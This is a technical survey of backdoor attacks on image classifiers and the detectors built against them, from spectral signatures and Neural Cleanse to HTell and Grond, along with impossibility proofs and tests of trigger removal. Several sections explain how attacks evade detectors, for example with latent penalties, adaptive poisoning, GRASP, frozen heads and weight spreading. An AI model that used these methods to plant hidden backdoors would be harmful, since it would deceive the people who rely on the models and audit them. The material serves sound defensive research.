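Other detectors inspect the training data. The defender trains a network on the suspect dataset and collects the features of every example with a given label. If the attacker has labelled triggered cats as trucks, the "truck" examples include both real trucks and these cats. These detectors rely on the two groups lying apart in feature space, a property called latent separability.

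Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for this separation. The network may learn to respond so strongly to the trigger that this response outweighs all other features. Or it may learn the trigger as a rule separate from how it recognises trucks, so triggered cats and real trucks need not have similar features.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues look for the two groups directly by clustering the activations within each class. When Qi and colleagues tested this method, the defender discarded any cluster that made up less than 35% of its class.

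Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, instead give each example a score. Let h̄ be the average feature vector of all examples with a given label, and let v be the direction, of length one, along which their features vary most. The score of example i is

τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network. In the original experiments, this often removed all the poisoned examples. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same calculation to models that process code.

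The score works only if v points towards the poisoned examples. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean images and 150 poisoned ones, and the two groups have the same spread but centres a distance D apart. The gap between the centres then adds about 0.028D² to the variance along the line joining them. If the clean features have a standard deviation of 0.5 along that line and 1 along the direction in which they vary most, the variances are 0.25 and 1, so the gap must add more than 0.75 before v points towards the poisoned examples. D must then be more than about 5.1. If the groups are closer together, v points along an ordinary difference among trucks, and the score no longer singles out the poisoned examples.

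The detector did badly against the hidden-trigger attack. Saha and colleagues specified which class contained the poison and had the detector select 135 suspicious images. For most pairs of classes, it selected none of the 100 poisoned images, and for the best pair it selected about half. A random choice of 135 from the 900 images in the class would have included about 15 poisoned ones. Along the direction v, the poisoned images must have been closer to the class average than many clean images.

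That is surprising, because the attack optimises the poisoned images to have the features of patched images from another class. The limit on how much the poisoned images' pixels may change probably keeps their features from matching fully.

### Invisible triggers often leave a cluster

A trigger that is hard to notice in the image can still produce a separate cluster. Qi and colleagues compared detectors on CIFAR-10, using 150 mislabelled poisoned images in each attack. One of the detectors was SPECTRE, a later method that uses robust statistics to reduce the poison's influence on its estimates. The table shows the share of poisoned images each detector removed, and the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining on the data SPECTRE left. Qi and colleagues designed the last two attacks.

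| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blend | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| SSBA | 63.5% | 0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Input-Aware | 87.8% | 30.6% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the images poisoned by SSBA and Input-Aware, even though both attacks make a different trigger for each image, which should defeat a search for one shared pattern. This worked because the network had still learned to map the varied triggers to similar features. Qi and colleagues also found that poisoned and clean images formed separate clusters when they used WaNet to poison 2% of the data. Warping the image therefore violates the assumption behind Neural Cleanse, but not necessarily the assumption of latent separability.

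To remove the cluster, the attacker has to change the features, which attacks with latent penalties do during training. Zhong and colleagues tested their penalty by also training a network without it. They then pruned both networks, deleting neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. In the CelebA network trained without the penalty, deleting 504 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the head lowered clean accuracy by about 3 percentage points and reduced the ASR to 23.5%. With the penalty, pruning could not lower the ASR without also lowering clean accuracy, because the network had come to use the same neurons for triggered and clean images.

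Zhao and colleagues report similar resistance for DEFEAT. After they pruned 95% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 network, the ASR was still above 90%, while clean accuracy had fallen to about 60%. They also tried neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes the network on clean images under the guidance of a second network. On ImageNet, 20 rounds of distillation reduced the ASR from 94.3% to 7.5% for BadNets, but only from 99.0% to 80.0% for DEFEAT. The ASR fell to 36.0% for WaNet and 31.7% for DFST, so their warp and style triggers gave less protection than DEFEAT's latent penalty.

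The DFST, DEFEAT and Zhong results all come from attackers testing their own backdoors against the detectors of their time. Particular detectors failed, usually at a default threshold, but that can't prove the backdoors are undetectable, and newer detectors look for other traces.

### Removing the cluster by poisoning alone

An attacker must control training to use latent penalties. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who can only poison the data could also prevent the cluster from forming. Their attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, adapt the ordinary Blend and patch triggers.

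Both attacks add the trigger to some images without changing their labels, so a cat image with the trigger may be labelled "truck" or "cat". If the network responded to the trigger alone, it would misclassify the correctly labelled images, so it must also use the rest of the picture. This makes the strong, separate response that clustering detects less likely.

The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. Qi and colleagues compensate by using partial or faint triggers during training and a stronger one at test time. They also vary the training triggers so that the poisoned images spread out in feature space. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate before any defence was 76.5% for Adap-Blend and 97.5% for Adap-Patch. Clean accuracy was within about half a percentage point of an unpoisoned network's.

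Adap-Blend needed both parts of its design. When Qi and colleagues left out the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison instead of 6.9%. When they kept those images but used the same full trigger in training and testing, SPECTRE removed 28.0%, and the ASR before any defence was only 52.1%.

How well the attacks evade detection depends on the network, the dataset and the number of mislabelled images. In a VGG16 network, spectral signatures removed more than half of the poisoned images in both attacks. On traffic signs, they removed 74.4% of Adap-Patch's poison, but also a quarter of the clean data. The attacks also became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 mislabelled images instead of 150, because the network learned a strong response to the trigger despite the correctly labelled examples.

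Neural Cleanse, which doesn't depend on clusters, worked against Adap-Patch but largely failed against Adap-Blend. After the defender retrained the network using the recovered trigger, the ASR was 2.2% for Adap-Patch and 72.4% for Adap-Blend. For the ordinary versions of these triggers, it was 1.7% for BadNets and 87.5% for Blend. Whether Neural Cleanse could find the trigger depended on the trigger's size, not on whether the attack hid the cluster.

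### Making an ordinary patch hard to find

A small patch can also evade trigger inversion if the search has trouble finding it. Neural Cleanse starts from a random mask and pattern and improves them by gradient descent on the loss. This works best when patterns that only roughly resemble the trigger also activate the backdoor, because the search then has a larger region to find.

In *Gradient Shaping* (2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues measured the width of this region by finding the smallest change to a trigger that stops it from working. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse was better at detecting backdoors whose triggers tolerated larger changes, and this tolerance accounted for about 60% of the variation in its performance.

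Their attack, GRASP, makes the region narrower. Besides the usual poisoned images, the attacker adds a smaller number of correctly labelled images with a noisy trigger. The network learns to respond to the exact trigger but not to close variants. WaNet's noisy warps, DFST's detoxification and the correctly labelled images in Qi and colleagues' attacks similarly teach the network when not to respond.

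Zhu and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results on VGG16 networks for Neural Cleanse and two later trigger-inversion methods, K-arm and Pixel.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | K-arm | Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
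| BadNets | 79.9% | 85.3% | 91.8% |
| BadNets with GRASP | 54.7% | 60.1% | 80.2% |
| DEFEAT | 65.2% | 77.8% | 69.6% |
| DEFEAT with GRASP | 58.8% | 71.6% | 61.4% |
| Adap-Blend | 67.1% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Adap-Blend with GRASP | 54.2% | 57.2% | 62.8% |

The BadNets patch with GRASP was harder for Neural Cleanse and K-arm to detect than DEFEAT without GRASP. A conspicuous square can therefore evade some detectors better than a trigger designed to be inconspicuous in both pixels and features. Pixel still detected the GRASP patch fairly well, so how well GRASP hides the patch depends on which detector the defender uses.

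The results for plain DEFEAT also qualify Zhao and colleagues' claim that it evades detection. Neural Cleanse does not flag networks with an index below 2, but its AUC of 65.2% shows that its scores still partly separate backdoored networks from clean ones. Likewise, Zhu and colleagues measured an AUC of 67.4% for ABS on DFST, which ABS had missed completely in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Each figure is uncertain because Zhu and colleagues trained only 24 clean networks, and 24 backdoored ones for each attack, across three datasets and four architectures.

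With GRASP, the masks that the search recovered overlapped with the real trigger by less than 20%, compared with roughly 10% to 60% for the same attacks without it. The recovered patterns often worked on clean networks too, so the search had probably found natural weaknesses of the kind *Pick your Poison* describes.

### How a hidden trigger can still cause a shift

Even if a backdoor is a consistent shift in feature space, an attacker can make triggered features look like clean ones to a clustering detector. The directional account describes how the trigger changes the features of a given image, such as a cat. The detector has no untriggered copy of that cat to compare against, so it compares the triggered cat with real trucks, which share its label.

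Let μₛ be the average features of clean images from the source classes, μₜ the average for clean images from the target class, and μ′ the average for triggered images. Then

μ′ − μₛ = (μₜ − μₛ) + (μ′ − μₜ)

The backdoor's average shift, μ′ − μₛ, is the sum of two terms. The first, μₜ − μₛ, is the ordinary difference between the source classes and the target class. The second, μ′ − μₜ, is the gap that a clustering detector is designed to detect. Zhong and colleagues' penalty closes this gap by pulling the triggered features towards μₜ, so the shift equals the ordinary difference between the classes.

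In the toy network, the clean cat is at (4, 0.5), the clean dog is at (−4, 0.5), and the target score is the second feature. Suppose clean images of the target class are centred at (0, 5). An ordinary backdoor might move the cat to (4, 9) and the dog to (−4, 9). The network assigns both to the target class, but each is 5.7 units from that class's centre, so they could form separate clusters. A latent penalty would instead move both animals to (0, 5), among the clean target images. Their average shift would be (0, 4.5), the difference between the target class's centre and the average of the clean cat and dog. Adding this shift to the clean cat gives (4, 5), where the target class has a probability of 73%.

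A latent penalty can therefore hide a backdoor without removing its direction. The direction is no longer distinctive, because a clean network has the same difference between its classes. Deleting that direction from the weights would probably make the network worse at recognising the target class, as happened in some of the vision transformers. The pruning results are consistent with this, since clean accuracy and attack success rate fell together under the penalty.

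DEFEAT needs a different explanation, because its penalty compares each triggered image with its own clean version, using the outputs of frozen classifiers. In ResNet34, the last of these classifiers takes the same features as input as the network's own head. To satisfy both terms of the objective, the trigger has to shift these features in a direction that changes the head's output but hardly affects the frozen classifier's. This shift doesn't have to move the triggered cat's features into the middle of the truck features. Zhao and colleagues use heat maps to illustrate that clean and triggered features are similar, but they don't report the distance between them.

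Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on images labeled as poisoned or clean. For Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, it still found a difference between the two groups, though a much smaller one than for ordinary attacks. Experimenters who steer a model have a similar advantage because they know the trigger. A defender who has to find the groups without labels may miss a direction that is easy to measure once the trigger is known.

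This account of latent penalties is a geometric argument that steering experiments have not yet tested, and none of the seven attacks in the vision transformer study used such a penalty. Matching the averages also doesn't make the whole distributions match. Zhong and colleagues' penalty pulls every triggered image towards the same point, while real trucks are spread around it, so the triggered images may form an unusually tight clump in the middle of the class. The spectral score would miss such a clump because it is lowest for examples near the average.

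## What traces do these triggers still leave?

Attack papers usually test stealth by running existing detectors, but a backdoor that evades a detector may still leave traces that the detector doesn't examine. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces themselves, which they call footprints, in the pixels, features and weights. They ran ten attacks, most at two poison rates, on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The main comparison covers 76 backdoored ResNet18 networks, and they repeated part of the work on VGG16 and a small vision transformer.

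### How to measure a footprint

The input measures compare an image with its triggered copy. Some add up the changes in pixel values, and others estimate how different the two pictures look. The two kinds can give different results for a patch, which changes only a few pixels but by a large amount.

For the features, one measure is the silhouette score, which shows whether poisoned and clean examples form separate groups. Let a be an example's average distance to its own group, and b its average distance to the other group. The example's score is

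(b − a) / max(a, b)

This score is near 1 when the groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. Tajalli and colleagues first reduce the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, which doesn't preserve distances, so the score describes how separated the groups are in the t-SNE map better than in the original features.

They also measure the distance between the features of clean and triggered images along the final layer's weight vectors, as Doan and colleagues did in their attack.

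The weight measures look at channels, the parts of a convolutional layer that each respond to one kind of pattern. UCLC is an upper bound on how much a channel can amplify a change in its input. TAC is the average change in a channel's output when the trigger is present. Tajalli and colleagues combine the two in a new measure, TUP:

(TAC in the backdoored network / TAC in a clean network) × UCLC

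A channel scores highly if it strongly influences later layers and reacts to the trigger much more than a clean network's channel does.

A defender can't use most of these measures because they require knowing the trigger or which examples are poisoned. Only UCLC can be computed from the weights alone. A large footprint shows that a backdoor leaves traces, but not how a defender could find them.

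### No attack is quiet everywhere

The table gives each attack's average percentile among the networks for the same dataset. The smallest footprint is 0 and the largest is 1. DFBA edits a finished model so that a patch activates a single channel in each layer.

| Attack | Trigger | Input | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Blended picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
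| WaNet | Warp | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BPP | Fewer colour levels | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Blended picture | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Optimised noise | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Optimised noise | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Style | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

WaNet barely changes the picture, but it leaves as large a trace in the weights as a BadNets patch. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, its highest TAC was 10.7, compared with 3.9 for BadNets. Its features are harder to interpret because the poisoned images split into subgroups by their original class, which lowers the silhouette score even if each subgroup is easy to tell apart from the target class. Tajalli and colleagues therefore added a measure that compares each subgroup with the target class separately, and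 WaNet ranks differently on it.

DFST, the sunset attack, has the largest feature footprint of the nine attacks that plant a backdoor through training. Cheng and colleagues designed its detoxification to stop the network from relying on a few neurons, not to mix triggered images with clean ones, so the large footprint is less surprising than it may seem for an attack designed around deep features. DFST does better in TUP, with a figure of 3.7 against 16.2 for BadNets on CIFAR-10 at 5% poison.

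Some of the trace DFST leaves in feature space probably has nothing to do with the backdoor. A sunset filter changes the whole picture, so it would shift the features in a clean network too, and the feature measures don't subtract that shift. TUP accounts for it by dividing by the clean network's response, but this favours triggers that change the image a lot, because a large change in the pixels produces a large response. This may partly explain why TUP tends to be low when the total change in pixel values is high, the strongest relation Tajalli and colleagues found between measures from different spaces.

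A small footprint in one space is a poor predictor of a trigger's footprint in the others. The average rank correlation was −0.11 between input and feature measures and −0.24 between input and weight measures. Tajalli and colleagues take the negative figures as a sign that hiding a trigger in the pixels can make it more conspicuous inside the model. But their confidence intervals, which allow for similarities between networks with the same attack, include zero in both cases, so the data support independence better than a trade-off.

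### Quiet because it failed

Adap-Patch has the smallest average feature footprint, but many of its backdoors didn't work. Only two of its eight networks reached an ASR of 60%. On CIFAR-10, its ASR was 92.2% with 0.3% of the data poisoned, but only 30.1% with 5% poisoned. On the other three datasets, its ASR was no more than 3% with 0.3% poisoned.

A failed backdoor looks stealthy if you measure only the distance between clean and triggered features, because the trigger hardly affects the network. On Tiny ImageNet, BPP had an attack success rate of 98.4% and a feature distance of 1.36 at 5% poison. At 0.3% poison, the success rate was 4.7% and the distance was 0.05.

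To check for this, Tajalli and colleagues removed every network with an ASR below 60%, and then every network below 80%. BPP still had the smallest footprint in the input, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. But the stricter filter left only one Adap-Patch network and one Grond network, so they trained 14 more of each, with new random seeds and in some cases a new target class. Thirteen of the 15 Adap-Patch networks had an ASR of at least 80%. Their silhouette scores were between 0.02 and 0.20, while the lowest score among 28 networks with BadNets, Blend, WaNet or BPP was 0.37. So Adap-Patch can work without producing a separate cluster, though not reliably across datasets.

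The distance along the final layer's weight vectors did not separate Adap-Patch from those attacks. The directional account would predict this, since triggered images can mix with clean ones and still have moved far from where they started. Another possible reason is that the silhouette score uses the poisoned training images, while the distance uses test images, on which Adap-Patch's trigger is stronger.

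Results also depend on the network. The attacks ranked similarly by feature footprint on ResNet18 and VGG16 but quite differently on the vision transformer. On the transformer, WaNet's attack success rate fell from 98.5% to 22.1% and BPP's from 99.8% to 3.5%.

### Searching for a trigger in feature space

Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch, so a natural improvement is to search for a common effect on the features instead. Wang and colleagues built FeatureRE on their idea that a trigger gives some of the features fixed values. For each class, the defender searches for a function F that alters images, together with a mask m and a pattern t in feature space. If a is the feature vector of an altered image, the search wants

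m a ≈ m t

with the multiplication running feature by feature, so that the altered images agree on the features that the mask selects. The search also limits the size of the mask and the spread of the selected features, and requires the altered images to fall into the class under test. F could be a warp or a style, because nothing requires it to paste the same pixels onto every image.

This works only if triggered images are closely alike in a small set of features. Yu and colleagues tested FeatureRE on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks, using both patches and more complex triggers. FeatureRE found 44.0% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the clean ones, even though they had tuned its threshold for each dataset and architecture. Neural Cleanse did no worse. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 47.2% for Neural Cleanse, but its results for the four datasets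 average about 56%. FeatureRE also averaged more than three hours per network.

A year after FeatureRE, *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) made the search more general. It learns a transformation from pixels into another space, such as frequencies, and optimises the mask and pattern there. A trigger that looks complicated in pixels may be a simple pattern in the right space. According to Reese and colleagues, the recovered triggers had an average ASR of 95.6% across nine architectures and eight attacks.

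That figure shows that the search finds inputs that work, but a detector must also avoid flagging clean networks. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that UNICORN tended to flag every class as a backdoor target, even in networks trained only on clean data.

BTI-DBF, a method from 2024, avoids searching class by class. It starts from what the defender does know, which is how the network classifies clean images. As *BAN* (2024) explains, the defender looks for a feature mask m that minimises

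L(head(m h), y) − L(head((1 − m) h), y)

where h is a clean image's feature vector and y its true label. The features that the mask keeps should be enough to classify the image, and the features that it removes should be useless for that purpose. The removed features are the suspects. The defender then trains a generator to alter images so that the suspect features change a lot and the others change very little.

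*BAN* points out that the formula doesn't limit the size of the mask. Keeping more features generally makes the first loss smaller and the second larger, so the search can end with a mask that keeps every feature and marks none as suspect. *BAN* fixes this by replacing the step with a constrained one.

BTI-DBF recovers image-wide triggers less well than patches, even when the pattern is fixed. *REFINE* (2025) found that it recovered a BadNets patch well but returned something very different from the real trigger for Blend. *Checkerboard* (2026), which introduces a clean-label attack with a dense pattern over the whole picture, had a similar result on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The network spread the generator's images almost evenly over the classes, so the generator had not found the backdoor. *Checkerboard* suggests that the trigger and the picture's content are hard to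 separate because they overlap everywhere. Searching in feature space therefore still depends on assumptions about the trigger's form.

### Looking for a shortcut in a transformer's weights

Another approach works without searching for a trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues found that vision transformers often recognise subtle triggers in early layers, and reasoned that these layers might then write directly towards the target class. In a clean network, early layers should not strongly favour any one label.

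Their test uses only the weights. For each class i, take its weight vector cᵢ from the head and an output matrix W from one of the first layers. The entries of cᵢᵀW measure how strongly each of that layer's inputs can push the residual stream towards class i. The class's score is the sum of all entries, ignoring signs, that exceed a threshold t. A class is suspicious if its score stands far above the rest:

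Z = (highest score − second-highest score) / spread of the other scores

A value above 3 counts as a backdoor. (If the spread is smaller than t, the test divides by t instead.)

The test easily detected WaNet and BPP across many choices of threshold and number of layers. SSBA was borderline, and the test failed completely on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. These results are nearly the reverse of Neural Cleanse's, and they fit the steering results, in which a patch's effect reached the class token later than a warp's. The test takes about a minute per model and needs no images. But the defender has to choose the threshold and the number of layers, and the main paper gives no false-positive rate for clean models. Karayalçin and colleagues expect that an attacker who controls training could evade the test fairly easily.

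### Feeding noise to the head

HTell, a detector from Yu and colleagues, feeds random vectors directly into the network's head, without using images or the feature extractor. They argue that planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class, so random vectors should land there unusually often.

The toy network, for example, has a fur score for cats and a metal score for trucks. If both features are random numbers between 0 and 1, it classifies half of the random vectors as trucks. If training doubles the truck class's weight to make the trigger more effective, the network classifies a vector as a truck whenever twice its metal exceeds its fur, which happens 75% of the time. Adding a bias of 0.5 to the original truck score instead would raise the share to about 88%.

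HTell averages the probability of each class over N random vectors,

rᵢ = (1/N) Σ pₙᵢ

and flags the network if the largest average exceeds a threshold. For one architecture it uses a related measure that gives more weight to occasional strong responses. On 4,850 backdoored networks and 426 clean ones, it detected 99.0% of the backdoors, with a false-positive rate of 2.1%, in about 13 milliseconds per network.

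The method also worked on attacks designed to hide the cluster of triggered images in feature space, so these attacks evidently still change the head. It caught all 44 networks with Adap-Patch backdoors and all 60 classifiers built on encoders poisoned with DRUPE, an attack that pulls the features of triggered images towards those of clean ones.

A simpler test would be to look for an unusually large weight in the head. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, explain why a single statistic isn't enough. If the trigger causes a large shift δ, training can raise the target's score by lengthening the weight vector w_t along δ. If δ is small, as they expect with many feature-space triggers, a longer w_t would do more harm than good, so training adjusts a few of its entries or raises the bias instead. In one ResNet18 with a Blend backdoor, the target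 class had the largest bias. Its weights had the highest upper quartile, but their median was similar to that of other classes. Their detector, DFBScanner, combines several such indicators. It found 97.2% of backdoored networks in a similar collection, with a false-positive rate of 0.95%.

HTell needs no images, but calibrating it requires other networks. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the threshold and the kind of noise for each architecture. For PreactResNet18, a variant of ResNet18, the detection rate was 98.1% with bell-shaped noise and 57.1% with uniform noise, while uniform noise was better for ResNet18 itself. A defender with an unfamiliar architecture would have to repeat the calibration.

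An attacker who knows about HTell can also avoid changing the head. Yu and colleagues trained clean networks, froze their heads, and then planted backdoors by training only the other layers. HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs, while clean accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. The frozen head is the same as a clean network's, so the trigger has to move images into the region that already belongs to the target class. Feeding the noise in one block earlier raised the detection rate to about 90%, but the attacker could presumably freeze that block as well.

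### Grond: spreading the backdoor across the weights

Xu and colleagues observed that attacks designed to hide in the pixels or features still relied on a few channels that reacted strongly to the trigger. They designed an attack, Grond, to remove this trace too. The attacker controls training and uses one faint noise pattern as the trigger. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and the attacker optimises it on a separate network so that it already pushes images towards the target class. The poisoned images all come from the target class and keep their correct labels.

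The new part happens after each round of training. The attacker computes UCLC for every channel and compares it with the average for the layer. If a channel satisfies

UCLC > average + u × standard deviation

where u is a fixed number, the attacker replaces its weights with the layer's average weights. The network then has to relearn the backdoor without that channel. Over many rounds the backdoor spreads over many channels, none of which stands out.

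Grond's backdoor could still act along a single direction, even though that direction is hard to find by inspecting channels one at a time. In a layer with four channels, a trigger that shifts them by (6, 0, 0, 0) and one that shifts them by (3, 3, 3, 3) each move the features 6 units in a fixed direction. Deleting the most responsive channel removes all of the first shift but leaves (3, 3, 3, 0) of the second, which still moves the features 4.5 units along its original direction. The experiments don't test whether the average shift would still reveal Grond's direction to someone who had the trigger.

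On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, Grond's ASR was 98.0%. After pruning, it still averaged 91.7% across four methods, compared with 2.6% for WaNet and 28.4% for DFST. A pruning method that removes channels with a high UCLC cut Grond's ASR to 4.0% without the weight replacement, but only to 87.9% with it. Xu and colleagues also used the trigger to find the channels that responded to it most, but deleting those channels also damaged clean accuracy. For ten older attacks, the same procedure could remove the backdoor and keep accuracy high.

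The trigger-inversion methods also did badly. Xu and colleagues trained 20 backdoored networks at each of three poison rates and counted how many each detector caught.

| Detector | 5% poison | 1% poison | 0.5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| FeatureRE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UNICORN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BTI-DBF | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Xu and colleagues report zero detections for UNICORN even though it tends to flag every class, presumably because they counted a detection only if the method singled out the correct class. They suggest that FeatureRE failed because it depends on a strong, separate response in feature space, which Grond doesn't need.

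Tajalli and colleagues confirmed that Grond has the smallest footprint in the weights, but two of Grond's four designers also worked on that study. A low UCLC was also to be expected, because Grond reduces UCLC during training. On TAC, which Grond doesn't target directly, the repeated Grond runs overlapped with ordinary attacks. Grond was also less effective outside CIFAR-10, with an ASR between 43.5% and 58.7% on CIFAR-100, and 1.8% on Imagenette at the lower poison rate. Yu and colleagues don't report testing HTell on Grond or DFST, so it remains open whether random noise would expose them.

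### What the impossibility proofs cover

Experiments can only show that particular detectors miss particular backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient method will detect. Its two results differ in what the defender can see.

If the defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs, the attacker can hide a backdoor in any model by using a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but a program can check one without the key. The attacker adds such a check to the model, so that the model's output changes when the input carries a valid signature. The defender would have to forge a signature to find a triggered input by experiment. The proof that the backdoor stays hidden does not cover a defender who can open the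 model and look for the added check.

The other result holds even when the defender has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to certain algorithms that draw their features at random and train only the part of the model that uses them. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random draw. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered features from honest random ones. The networks in Tajalli and colleagues' study learn their features, so this proof doesn't cover them.

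The paper concludes that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under its assumptions, meaning that no efficient detector can catch every backdoor. A detector can still catch every BadNets patch, and the proofs don't show that WaNet, DFST or Grond is undetectable.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result for a defender who sees all the weights to a large class of deep feedforward networks. Its guarantee is also stronger in one respect, because it holds however much computing power the defender uses. The backdoored and honestly trained models are close in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two training procedures give to any outcome. If that distance is 0.01, any test that flags 5% of honest models flags at most 6% of backdoored ones.

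Unlike the backdoors in image classifiers, these let an attacker with a secret find, for any input, a distant input that the network maps to an unusually similar output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can find such a pair in a reasonable time. Backdoored and honest models are nearly indistinguishable, so honest models must almost always contain such pairs too, but the attacker knows where they are in the backdoored model.

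Khaddaj and colleagues prove a different kind of limit, one that concerns the training data and doesn't involve cryptography. Suppose a dataset contains many photographs of tennis balls, all labelled "dog". An attacker may have added them, or dog owners may have taken a lot of pictures in the park. If both would produce the same dataset, no method can tell which happened. A defender must therefore assume something about what natural data look like or how a backdoor differs from other features.

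Their own assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They formalize this assumption and use it to derive a detection algorithm that has theoretical guarantees and worked in their experiments. The guarantees no longer hold if the attacker makes the backdoor weaker than some natural feature. Qi and colleagues try to do something close to this with adaptive attacks that discourage the network from relying on the trigger alone.

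### Triggers that nobody planted

Networks trained on ordinary data also contain features that work like triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched such networks for the kinds of triggers attackers use, including patches and patterns that vary from image to image. In a normally trained DenseNet-161, triggers that varied by image made the network classify every cat in the test as a bird. The paper attributes these weaknesses to problems in how people build datasets and train models. *Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, 2026) studies a possible source, statistical signals that occur naturally in vision datasets and can act like backdoor triggers.

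Such triggers complicate the evaluation of every detector that works by trigger inversion. If UNICORN recovers a pattern with an ASR of 95%, the pattern may be the attacker's trigger or a weakness that the network would have had anyway. Flagging a clean network counts as a false positive when testing for tampering, even though the detector may have found a vulnerability that an attacker could use. To show tampering, the defender needs evidence that the recovered trigger is unusual compared with those in clean networks of the same architecture, trained on similar data.

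## Does removing the trigger remove the backdoor?

A defender who has found a trigger can retrain the network to ignore it, and usually judges the repair by how far that trigger's attack success rate (ASR) falls. Abad and colleagues argue that this test is too easy to pass. They see a backdoor as a weak region of feature space that many inputs can reach, so other triggers can still reach it after one is blocked.

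### Many pixel changes, one shift

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which ResNet18 compresses into 512 features. Abad and colleagues argue that many different changes to the pixels must therefore cause nearly the same shift in the features. The attacker's trigger is one of these changes, and they call the others alternative triggers. Retraining may stop the original trigger from causing the shift, but the target class's weight vector can still point largely along the backdoor direction d. Any other input that causes the shift will then still get the target label.

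To find alternative triggers, Abad and colleagues built a feature-guided attack. For a clean image x, it searches for a small change r that minimises

L(x + r, t) − βA(r), while |r| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here A(r) measures how well the resulting shift in features, h(x + r) − h(x), lines up with d. The loss pulls the image towards the target class, and the alignment term favours changes that shift the features in the same direction as the original trigger. The weight β was 1 in the main experiments, and the search ran for 200 steps.

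This attacker needs both the network's weights and the original trigger to compute d. The search also produces a separate noise pattern for each image, whereas an ordinary patch works on all images, so the term "alternative trigger" overstates the result.

With ε set to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, the guided search moved 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images to the target class in each of four backdoored ResNet18 networks. Its lowest success rate was 63%, for an Input-Aware backdoor on Tiny ImageNet.

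### After the repair

Abad and colleagues then repaired the four CIFAR-10 networks using two methods and searched again. The first method, BAN, adds adversarial noise to the neurons while fine-tuning on clean images. It is based on the assumption that this noise pushes a backdoored network towards the target class in particular, and the fine-tuning is meant to remove that tendency. The second method was neural attention distillation (NAD), with a clean network as the teacher.

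| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Guided search after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Guided search after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A success rate of about 10% is what chance would give with ten classes, so by the usual test both methods had nearly always removed the backdoor. The guided search still reached the target class for most images. (Abad and colleagues give a default ε of 32 in the main text and 8 in the appendix, and don't state which they used here.)

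They also tried the most direct repair, fine-tuning on triggered images with their correct labels. This reduced the original trigger's success rate to close to chance for every attack except Input-Aware, whose trigger differs from image to image. Noise patterns found before the repair often still worked afterwards, and a new search on the repaired network again succeeded.

### Backdoor or ordinary weakness?

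Networks with ordinary training are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and an attacker who knows the weights can usually alter an image so that the network assigns it to a chosen class. These results are therefore not strong evidence of a surviving backdoor unless we know how much of the guided search's success comes from the backdoor.

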